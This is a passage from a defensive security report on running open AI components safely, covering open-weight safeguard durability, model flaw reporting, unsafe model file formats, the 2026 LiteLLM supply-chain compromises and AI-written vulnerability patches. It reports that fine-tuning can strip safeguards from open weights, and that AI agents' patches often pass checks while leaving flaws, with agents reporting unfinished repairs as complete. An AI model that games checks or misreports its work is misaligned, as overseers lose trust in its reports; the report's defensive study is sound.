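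Filtering training data seems to work better on dangerous knowledge than on dangerous skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words). Models with safeguards added only after training had lost their protection with less than a tenth as much further training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

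A model can't easily guess facts about a pathogen if it has never read them. Hacking depends much more on reading and debugging code, which every developer wants a model to do well. This probably explains why Moonshot's filter removed so little, and it suggests that developers can't filter out much more without making the model a worse programmer.

Another approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates attempts to remove a safeguard and adjusts the weights until those attempts fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of training meant to remove them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested this method and an earlier one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack could defeat both,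 and warned that such defences can easily look more durable than they are. A developer can train only against attacks it anticipates, and can't respond to others after release. The method may still be worth using to make attacks harder, but developers shouldn't release a model on the assumption that its safeguards will hold.

Staged release does not change a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, gave selected security partners access in the meantime, and then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable security models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

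Two weeks is seldom long enough to repair flaws everywhere, even though it is long enough to find them. If a partner found a bug on the first day and the maker released a patch on the second, users would still have only 12 days to install it, and most British businesses have no policy of updating that fast. A delay of several months would help more. In effect, defenders with access to closed models already get such a delay because open models lag behind closed ones, but defenders who depend on open models do not.

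Developers can also use test results to decide how much to release, and outside assessments are most useful for this decision. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 21% for GLM-5.2, the leading open model only weeks before, and 57% for Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards switched off. Such results can inform a decision to withhold weights only if testers get access before the weights are published.

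### Reporting a flaw in a model

People who find a fault in vLLM know where to send it, but the arrangements for reporting a fault in a model are much less developed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares flaw reporting in AI with that in software security. It proposes that researchers use a standard report form and follow agreed rules for testing, and that developers run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

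A standard form for reporting faults in models has to record more than a form for code does. An exploit for a program usually works each time under the same conditions, but a model may give a harmful answer in 30 of 1,000 attempts. The report has to state that rate, along with the exact version and settings, or nobody can tell whether a later version is better. Proving that a repair worked is even harder. If the corrected model gives no harmful answers in 300 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, since at that rate 300 attempts without a failure would happen about one time in twenty.

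Developers have since built parts of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 to invited researchers who found a general way past their safeguards on biological weapons. These programmes pay for one kind of flaw, so they are much narrower than the proposal. In August 2025 OpenAI also ran a public contest with $500,000 in prizes to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise in January 2026 that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems.

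The shared system for passing on reports is the hardest part to provide for open weights. A report to Anthropic about Claude reaches the one organisation that can act on it. A report about GLM-5.3 would have to reach Z.ai, the companies that host the model, everyone who has published a modified version and every council that runs its own copy, and nobody has a list of them. A site such as Hugging Face can put a warning on the model's download page, but the council's technician may have no reason to visit that page again.

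## Making open components safe to install and run

To set up the local model, the council's technician downloads a weights file, a container image and dozens of Python packages, all made by strangers. Several defences limit what an attacker can gain from this, and none of them requires hiding code or weights. Each checks something specific, and attackers or researchers have found ways past most of them.

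### Model files that run code

A weights file should contain only numbers, but one common format, Python's pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding a saved object. Python carries out those instructions when it loads the file, and they can call almost any function on the machine. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on a developer's computer when opened.

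Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to prevent this. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file consists of a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the tables of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader reads the numbers directly from disk, and the file contains no code to execute. Because the file holds only weights, the code that uses them has to come from elsewhere. vLLM includes this code for well-known models, but some models come with their own Python code, which is as risky as a pickle file if the technician allows it to run.

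Formats that store a whole model are harder to secure than Safetensors, whose loader can do much less. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined Keras and Skops, two formats that describe the model in text instead of using pickle. It reported six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious model run code. The text could name functions for the loader to fetch, and the loader did not check the names strictly enough. Keras's "safe mode" also did nothing for files in its older format and gave no warning. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode, though Keras later fixed the flaws.

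PyTorch takes another approach with a restricted loader, which lets a pickle file call only functions on a short approved list. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15% contained a model the restricted loader would refuse. Some libraries therefore switch the loader off. Their tool, also called PickleBall, analyses a library's source code to identify which functions its models need and blocks the rest. It loaded 80% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones, although an attacker might still misuse the permitted functions.

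Model hubs also scan uploaded files, mostly by searching for functions known to be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, and Digregorio and colleagues found that exploits for the new flaws they had discovered could pass the scanners on Hugging Face. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in unsafe formats, mainly because it ignored formats other than pickle. The files could run code but were not necessarily malicious. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner marks a harmless language model with over a million downloads as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to confirm that the model was safe.

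A clean scan applies only to the file that was scanned. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* warns that a model's download address may later point to a different file, so the technician should request a fixed revision.

Figures for the use of safe formats vary with what researchers count. Among Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, 44.9% still contained a pickle file in March 2025 and 21% offered nothing else, according to Kellas and colleagues. Many of the others kept an old pickle file beside the safetensors version. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that just 6.6% of all models released with weights use safetensors, but that includes a great many models that hardly anyone downloads. The council is likely to choose a popular model, so the figures for popular repositories are more relevant.

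### Checking where a file came from

A digital signature lets a technician check that a file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. It does not show that the file is harmless, since the signer may have put a backdoor in it. It also offers little protection if someone steals the key.

With trusted publishing, a project no longer needs a long-lasting credential to upload releases to PyPI. Its build service instead proves its identity to PyPI and receives a credential that soon expires. The service can also attach an attestation, a signed record of the repository and build script that produced the file. According to Sigstore, the open-source project that provides the signing technology, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default and have no signing keys to manage.

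An attestation is useful only if someone checks it. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes a Python lock file that lists the exact packages to install and records who published each one. If a project's releases have always come from its build service and a new release has no record of this, a technician can find out why before installing it.

PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing and that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation. No one knows how many users verify these attestations, and there seems to be no comparable count of signed models.

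Attestations still require trust in the build service. With a reproducible build, the same source always produces an identical file, so anyone can rebuild a package and compare the result. A mismatch would reveal tampering during the build or upload, but malicious code in the source would appear in both copies. Outsiders can't check published weights this way without the training data and code.

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names every package in a system and its version. The council could use one to check within minutes whether a compromised package was on its server, including one it had never chosen to install, though the list would not block the package. Lists for models are much less complete. Of the 1.92 million Hugging Face models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 7.1% had declared training datasets and 29.6% had a declared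 base model. If someone finds a fault in a base model, the council may have no way to tell whether its own model inherited it.

### Limiting what reaches the server and what it can do

A lock file with checksums lets the technician's tools install only the exact files it lists. PyPI points out that version numbers alone are not enough, because only a checksum reveals that someone has changed a file. But a technician who updates the lock file while a malicious version is available will lock that version in. Old flaws also stay in place until someone updates the lock file.

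A delay before adopting new releases gives other people time to discover malware. Python's standard installer, pip, can enforce one from version 26.1 (Willison, 2026). In 2025 PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. A three-day delay would therefore avoid most malicious releases that are reported promptly. It would not have helped against the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks. The delay also holds back security fixes unless they are exempt, as they are by default in the update tools Dependabot and Renovate.

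Isolation limits the damage when an attack succeeds. The council can run vLLM in a container, under an account with few rights, with no internet access and no connections except from the gateway. An attacker who takes over vLLM with a damaged image could still read the requests passing through it but would struggle to send them anywhere. The harness's tools need similar isolation in case an agent is hijacked.

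Least privilege means giving each program only the rights it needs. The harness's key for the ticket system should let it open tickets but not read or delete them, and the gateway's key for Claude should have a spending limit.

Servers should also stay off the public internet unless someone has a reason to expose them. This year LiteLLM fixed a flaw that could let people without a password reach its management functions. According to LiteLLM, the flaw affected only servers that met three conditions, including that an attacker could send them requests with a forged address header. A gateway that accepts connections only from the council's own network is much harder to attack this way, even before the technician installs the fix.

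The table applies these measures to the self-hosted version of the council's assistant. It uses the same illustrative ratios of damage to effort as the earlier comparison with the hosted version.

| Where data enters or leaves | Measure | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page, behind an employee login | None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Documents the assistant searches | Tools can read but not send or delete anything | 3.0 | 2.0 |
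| Ticket system that the harness calls | Key that can only open tickets | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Gateway's administration page | Reachable only from two administrators' computers | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Inference server's port | Accepts only the gateway; server has few rights and no internet access | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Connections between the inference server's own processes | Moved to a private network inside the container | 1.3 | Removed |
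| Downloaded file of model weights | Safetensors only, at a fixed revision | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Only one entry point disappears. The assistant still needs the others, but an attacker can do less with most of them. The documents remain the weakest point, because no signature or file format can stop a resident from writing misleading text.

The table omits lock files, delays and attestations because they protect against a different danger, a harmful supplier update that the technician installs willingly. The two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 are a good test of these protections.

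### The LiteLLM compromises, measure by measure

In March, attackers used a compromised security scanner, Trivy, to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials, then uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* adds that LiteLLM's build script did not verify Trivy's checksum. JFrog has a commercial interest because it sells supply-chain security, but anyone could check this claim by reading the public script.

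LiteLLM then moved its releases to isolated build environments and adopted trusted publishing. On 21 October, its pipeline nevertheless "built, signed and published", in LiteLLM's words, a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public repository since May and led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. The attackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious release, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

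*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) reports that LiteLLM initially believed the tokens came from the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. LiteLLM has since warned that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete. If this one was right, two simple precautions, keeping the server off the internet and keeping credentials out of its logs, might have prevented the attack.

| Measure | March | October |
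|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM fixes the scanner's version and checksum | Stops the attack before the malicious scanner runs | No effect, because the attackers did not need the scanner |
| LiteLLM separates scanning from publishing | Stops the scanner from reading the publishing credentials | Already in place, and did not stop the attack |
| LiteLLM uses trusted publishing | Leaves no long-lasting PyPI credential to steal | Already in place, and did not stop the attack |
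| Users check attestations | Reveals the direct upload, if earlier releases had attestations | No effect, because the release came from the real pipeline |
| Users install from a lock file | Protects those who do not update during the attack | The same |
| Users wait three days | Protects them | Protects them, if the delay also covers container images |
| Users block unknown outgoing connections | Does not prevent installation, but hinders the theft of data | The same |
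| Users accept only safe model formats | No effect | No effect |

Trusted publishing removes the risk of a stolen upload credential, and after the March attack *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommended it because it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". It did not stop the October attackers, who took over the process that PyPI had agreed to trust. A similar attack had already hit Ultralytics, an image-recognition project that used trusted publishing and attestations. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the attestations helped investigators reconstruct the attack. They did not keep the malicious releases, which secretly mined cryptocurrency, from reaching users.

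LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing in November. This removes another secret that attackers could steal, but it would not have prevented the October release, because the pipeline itself signed it. Requiring approval with a physical security key might have prevented it, since stolen tokens alone would not have been enough.

In both cases, the measures that worked were those users took themselves. The malicious October version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, so waiting three days before installing new releases would have avoided it. LiteLLM's official container image had been safe in March, but in October the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images for more than two and a half hours. A council that downloaded an image by either label in that time would have received the malware. Specifying the checksum of an older image would have prevented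 this.

Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, lists cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and access keys for model services among the data the malware collected. It sent everything to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If the council's gateway could connect only to Anthropic and the local inference server, malware on it could not have reached that address, though malware elsewhere on the network still might. Separate, limited keys would also have reduced the value of anything stolen.

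### What developers report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied the security problems that developers discuss and the solutions they propose. They started from active Hugging Face models, followed links to related GitHub projects and collected about 2.2 million discussions. Few security discussions contain obvious keywords such as "vulnerability", so they trained a language model to recognise the rest. This produced 312,868 discussions, about 14% of the total. They then read a sample of 753 and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution.

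| Theme | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Developers have many remedies for faulty dependencies, such as upgrading a package or checking its signature, but very few for models and data. When a model misbehaves, they tend to change the prompt or filter the output. Nguyen and colleagues note that academic researchers have proposed defences for models and data, but developers rarely have practical tools that apply them.

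Unsafe file loading was among the most common specific problems, with 85 mentions. Some users of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, copied a start-up option without understanding it and exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet. Developers suggested running programs in sandboxes, but few did so, because it was complicated.

The count of 312,868 security discussions is probably too high. While sampling, Nguyen and colleagues found that 13% of the discussions they checked were not about security and discarded them. If that rate holds throughout, the true number is nearer 270,000. They also define security broadly. The largest group of problems, with 325 mentions, is crashes caused by incompatible files and software, which many engineers would call ordinary bugs. The finding that solutions for models and data are scarce depends less on this broad definition, because the researchers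 classified those themes separately. Only 320 discussions referred to a CVE record, so a council that relied on CVE records alone would miss most of what developers report.

### What a small team should do first

Few councils have someone who can spend weeks on all this, but the quickest measures are among the most effective. The table ranks them for a technician who already runs the server, and its times are rough estimates.

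| Rank | Measure | Time | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the gateway and inference server off the internet | An hour | Keeps out people who scan for open servers |
| 2 | Wait three days before installing anything except security fixes | Under an hour | Avoids malicious releases that others notice quickly |
| 3 | Accept only safetensors files at a fixed revision, without the model's own code | Under an hour | Stops code hidden in model files |
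| 4 | Give each program its own limited key | A day | Makes a stolen key less useful |
| 5 | Lock packages and container images by checksum | Half a day, then regular updates | Prevents unexpected changes |
| 6 | Run the server and tools in containers without general internet access | Several days | Limits theft and spread after a break-in |
| 7 | Generate a component list automatically | An hour or two | Speeds up the response to a warning |
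| 8 | Check attestations | A day or more | Detects some uploads made with stolen credentials |
| 9 | Rebuild packages from source | Weeks | Detects tampering during a build |

The first three would take an afternoon and need little attention afterwards. Checking attestations ranks low because most packages still lack them, and rebuilding packages makes more sense for a large company or a Linux distributor, which can share the results with everyone. A small open-source project should instead start with trusted publishing, which takes little effort to set up, and then protect its maintainers' accounts with physical security keys.

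Lock files are the measure most likely to go wrong in a small team. Outdated packages with known flaws were the most common dependency problem in the sample Nguyen and colleagues read, and a lock file that nobody updates keeps such packages installed. If the council can't assign someone to review updates every week, it should let security fixes install automatically and accept the small risk that one of them is malicious.

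## Can AI fix flaws as fast as it finds them?

Installing security fixes automatically helps the council only if someone has written them. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not noticeably change.

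If the number of flaws doubles and each fix takes as long as before, maintainers must be fixing roughly twice as many. But average repair times leave out reports that nobody has dealt with yet, so they can miss a growing backlog, such as the more than 4,000 reports from Anthropic that still lack a patch.

### From a crash to a patch

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds and repairs flaws without human help. Suppose such a system examines how the council's inference server handles image files. A language model reads the code for likely mistakes, while a fuzzer feeds the server huge numbers of malformed images. To prove a suspected flaw is real, the system must produce an input that makes the server fail, such as a damaged image that crashes it. The system usually builds the server with extra checks that stop the server at the first illegal use of memory and record where it happened.

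The model then reads the crash report and the surrounding code, looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system applies the patch, rebuilds the server and sends it the damaged image again. If the server doesn't crash, the system runs the project's own tests to see whether it still handles ordinary images correctly. If anything fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

The maintainer receives a proposed fix and a damaged image that reproduces the fault, which saves hours of work. The fix can still be wrong even if it stops the fault on that image and passes the project's tests, because many other images may trigger the same flaw and the tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

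### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for such systems from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source software that included curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on real ones. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that made the software fail earned up to two.

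In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 43 are 80% of the flaws found and 68% of those planted, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

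Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. DARPA compares that cost with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The $152 presumably leaves out the two years that teams spent building the systems, so the comparison makes them look cheaper than they are. But a bounty normally pays only for a report, and these systems also wrote patches.

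For *SoK*, an analysis of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had experts read the patches. Even among the more accurate systems, 16–21% of patches passed the automatic checks but were wrong. The researchers also tried two simpler tools on the same flaws, and the share was 38% for Claude Code and 46% for a minimal patching agent. Many of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they had the organisers' full records and also describe the winner's failures.

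Some of the wrong patches hid the crash and left its cause in place. Others blocked only one of the routes to the flaw, or changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program's memory use slowly grew.

A team could avoid bad patches by being selective. Every patch from Shellphish was correct, probably because its system fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes before submitting anything. But Shellphish earned only 54 points for patches, while the winner, Team Atlanta, earned 171 with an accuracy of 84%. The more selective system might well be better for a maintainer with little time.

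The ranking depended heavily on reliability. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably caused failures in the systems that finished second and third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using fairly ordinary techniques would have placed in the top three if it hadn't broken down.

### Making the finalists' systems usable

All seven teams published their systems as open source, but for months hardly anyone else could use them. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a competition cloud that no longer existed. Each team had also built its own tools for tracking model costs and testing patches, so nobody could easily combine one team's bug finder with another's patcher.

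OSS-CRS is a shared platform that supplies these tools. A user names a project and writes one configuration file. The platform then runs one or more systems on an ordinary machine, limits what each may spend, and passes crashes from one to another for patching. It works with any project already set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. Other projects first need test programs written for them.

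Chin and colleagues moved most of the winner's bug-finding software to the platform and ran it on eight projects, with a limit of 24 hours and $50 in model fees for each. It found ten unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. The researchers checked every patch by hand before sending it. By the time the paper was published, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet responded to the other six, even though the reports included patches.

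By April the total had risen to 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026). It also announced that OSS-CRS was joining the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation. The team also reviewed 630 AI-written patches and found that 20–40% passed every automatic check but were wrong. Collecting patches from several systems and choosing the one most likely to be correct did at least as well as the best single system.

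Cybersecurity Dive describes the contest's open tools as far cheaper to run than closed models such as Mythos. The $50 limit supports this, but only the software around the model is open. The trial used Claude and GPT-4o, which are both closed. A project can use an open-weight model instead, because OSS-CRS sends all its requests through LiteLLM. Relying on LiteLLM also means the project has to guard against the kind of attack that reached LiteLLM's users twice this year.

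### What the laboratories have shipped

In July 2026 Google began attaching patches to some of the reports that OSS-Fuzz sends to maintainers. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, receives the details of a crash, looks for its cause and writes a patch, which the service tests in isolation. The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. It sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and Google's engineers review each patch during the trial period.

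OpenAI pays more attention to the people who work with the model. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduced a programme with the security company Trail of Bits, whose engineers use OpenAI's models to search a project for flaws, discard false alarms, write patches and submit them as the maintainers prefer. Two undated counts, an earlier one from OpenAI and a later one in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, show the programme's growth.

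| | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Projects under review | 41 | 72 |
| Issues found | 858 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | 263 | 679 |
| Patches accepted upstream | 143 | 472 |
| Issues without a patch | 595 | 1,376 |

Maintainers had accepted patches for 17% of the issues at the earlier count and 23% at the later one. But the number of issues without a patch more than doubled, even though a security firm's staff and OpenAI's strongest models were working on them. The later count lists every patch as either accepted or still open, so it probably leaves out any that maintainers rejected. Maintainers quoted on the same page praise the programme, and one does so because its patches needed only minor changes. Trail of Bits chose the quotations, but they are consistent with the rise in accepted patches.

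OpenAI has also reported that a single run of one of its models confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each flaw could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost about $1,280 per flaw, according to *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Linux's maintainers still have to judge each patch.

De Wachter and colleagues searched more than 4,000 projects with a small open-weight model on three desktop machines and confirmed 187 memory flaws. The model only ranked suspicious code, and stronger AI agents and people had to check what it ranked highest. A small team now has the resources to find candidate flaws, but not to check them and write good patches.

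### Patches that only stop the crash

An AI agent that has to stop a crash tends to change the code where the crash happened. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, the compiler was supposed to bundle the values passed to a function into a list once there were 15. In one case it miscounted and left them separate. Another part of mruby then treated a single value as a list and crashed. The developers corrected the count. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which protected only one function. Similar functions still crashed, and in some cases the program carried on with the wrong data.

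*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents, including the top three systems from DARPA's contest, on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The correct fix for each flaw lies outside the functions named in the crash report. A patch had to stop the original input and others from triggering the flaw, and leave the program's normal output unchanged. The best three agents stopped the original input more than 97% of the time. Their success rate fell to 75–82% when patches also had to stop the other inputs, and to about half when they had to preserve normal behaviour as well. Across all 11 agents, testing only the original input overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83.

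Shen and colleagues chose flaws that shortcuts would not fix, so agents would probably do better on a random sample. Older tests overstate agents' ability. On one of them, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which the models had probably seen in training.

1Password, which makes a password manager, avoided that problem by choosing flaws too recent for the models to have learned. Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) calls bad patches FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The study covered six flaws in open-source software, including ones in the Linux kernel, Chrome and two pieces of AI software, Spring AI and Google's agent harness Gemini CLI. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to patch each flaw 540 times, making 6,480 attempts in all. The researchers excluded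 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look up the official fix.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some of the unwanted changes rejected valid input along with malicious input, and others replaced a list of what the program permits with a list of what it forbids. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were also fragile. Spring AI, for example, passed users' text to a component that could execute commands. The models often filtered out certain characters, but a sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one. A filter stops the known attack, but another attack may avoid the filtered characters.

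These figures describe difficult repairs. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet, one of the researchers, says they looked for flaws serious enough that defenders would want a quick fix. Each flaw needed changes in several places, and some of the prompts contained wrong information about the cause. Vetted information raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, while wrong information cut it to 15%. 1Password acknowledges that default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. A missing length check in a single function should be much easier to repair.

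Each attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a success rate of 26%, a clean fix would take about four attempts and cost roughly $8 to $11. Working out which of the four patches is clean costs more. Anthropic told 1Password that patches are being written faster than they are checked, and recommended testing them by running them rather than only reading them, and leaving the final decision to experts.

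### Attack and repair on the same flaws

AI's effect on security depends partly on whether a model that can exploit a flaw can also repair it. Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), using five software environments for which nobody had published the flaw or a fix. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, some still unpatched, and the fifth was a protocol variant they had built. They gave seven AI systems up to three hours for each attack or repair task. Predetermined test programs, not other language models, scored the results from 0 to 1.

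| Environment | Attack | Repair | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

AI systems scored higher on repairing flaws than on finding them in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, every system scored zero on repair. The researchers chose software they knew well, so the average difference of −0.164 is weak evidence about software in general. On a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scores were higher in both environments.

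The results by system include one that matters for defenders without access to closed models.

| Model | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0.593 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.044 | 0.217 |
| GPT, through OpenAI's vetted-access programme | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.519 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.533 | 0.000 |

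GLM-5.3 had the highest repair score of the seven. It completed nine comparisons where most others completed ten, but even a zero on the missing one would leave it in first place at 0.284. The sample is too small to show that GLM-5.3 is the best model for repair, but the result does suggest that a council or volunteer project could get repair work of similar quality from a model it runs itself. Attackers can run the same model, and its attack score is nearly equal to Opus 5's. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face with some safeguards off, so its low attack score may reflect safeguards more than ability.

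Heldt and colleagues also tested three older systems on 209 memory errors that were already public. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, 175 against 161, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Its balance looks better for defenders than GPT-5.5's because it exploited 40 fewer flaws. It also repaired three fewer, so the result is no reason to prefer it for repair.

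Attack and repair scores measure different achievements, so a repair score below an attack score doesn't prove that attackers are winning. If a flaw can be reached through three functions, an attacker needs only one of them for a complete success, but a defender who closes two still has a vulnerable program. The defender must also keep the program working, which the attacker need not care about. The gap between an attack score of 0.6 and a repair score of 0.3 therefore has no natural unit. Even on the 209 public flaws, where each result was pass or fail, a patch only had to build and stop the observed effects of the exploit to pass. Judging by PatchBench, some of those patches would fail a stricter test.

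To see how long repairs last, the researchers let attackers respond to them. In 524 periods between software changes, tests showed that the original exploit no longer worked. At least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of them, or about 18%. Some of these periods fell partway through a repair, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches. In another experiment, the attacker could read the defender's patch and won 115 of 117 rounds. The attacker also won whenever the patch failed to build or broke the program, so this count overstates how often the attacker defeated a working patch. The researchers examined only five rounds closely. In at least one, the first exploit stopped working, the attacker studied the patch and a later attack succeeded.

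The agents reported 12 repairs to nonpublic flaws as complete, but nine of these earned less than full marks. Telling the agents where in the source code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two. Someone who knows the code can therefore help an agent, but still needs to check the repairs it reports as complete.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

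Some flaws never need patching because the programming language prevents them. C and C++ let a program read or write memory beyond the space set aside for it, and such errors remain the largest class of serious flaws in programs written in those languages. Languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent most of these errors. If OpenSSL had been written in one of them, the missing length check behind Heartbleed would probably have led to a dropped connection instead of leaked passwords.

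Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google did this mainly by writing new code in safer languages and kept most of the old code. This is encouraging for large projects, since rewriting everything would cost far more and introduce new mistakes.

The council's own software shows the limits of this approach. The ShadowMQ flaws that spread from Meta's server to vLLM were in Python code, and Python already prevents most memory errors. The servers ran instructions hidden in the data they received, and a safer language does not prevent this. In DARPA's contest, 12 of the 18 real flaws were in Java programs. All seven planted flaws that neither the finalists nor the two simpler tools could patch were also in Java, and four were endless loops.

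Formal verification can rule out a class of flaw without changing the programming language. An engineer states a property precisely, such as "this program never reads outside its memory", and writes a mathematical proof that the code has it. A small program then checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, not just the inputs that somebody tests. This used to take a lot of labour. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

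In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Anthropic sells Claude, but the result does not depend on trusting the model, because a faulty proof would fail the check. That is a major advantage over AI-written patches, which can look right and pass every test while leaving the flaw in place.

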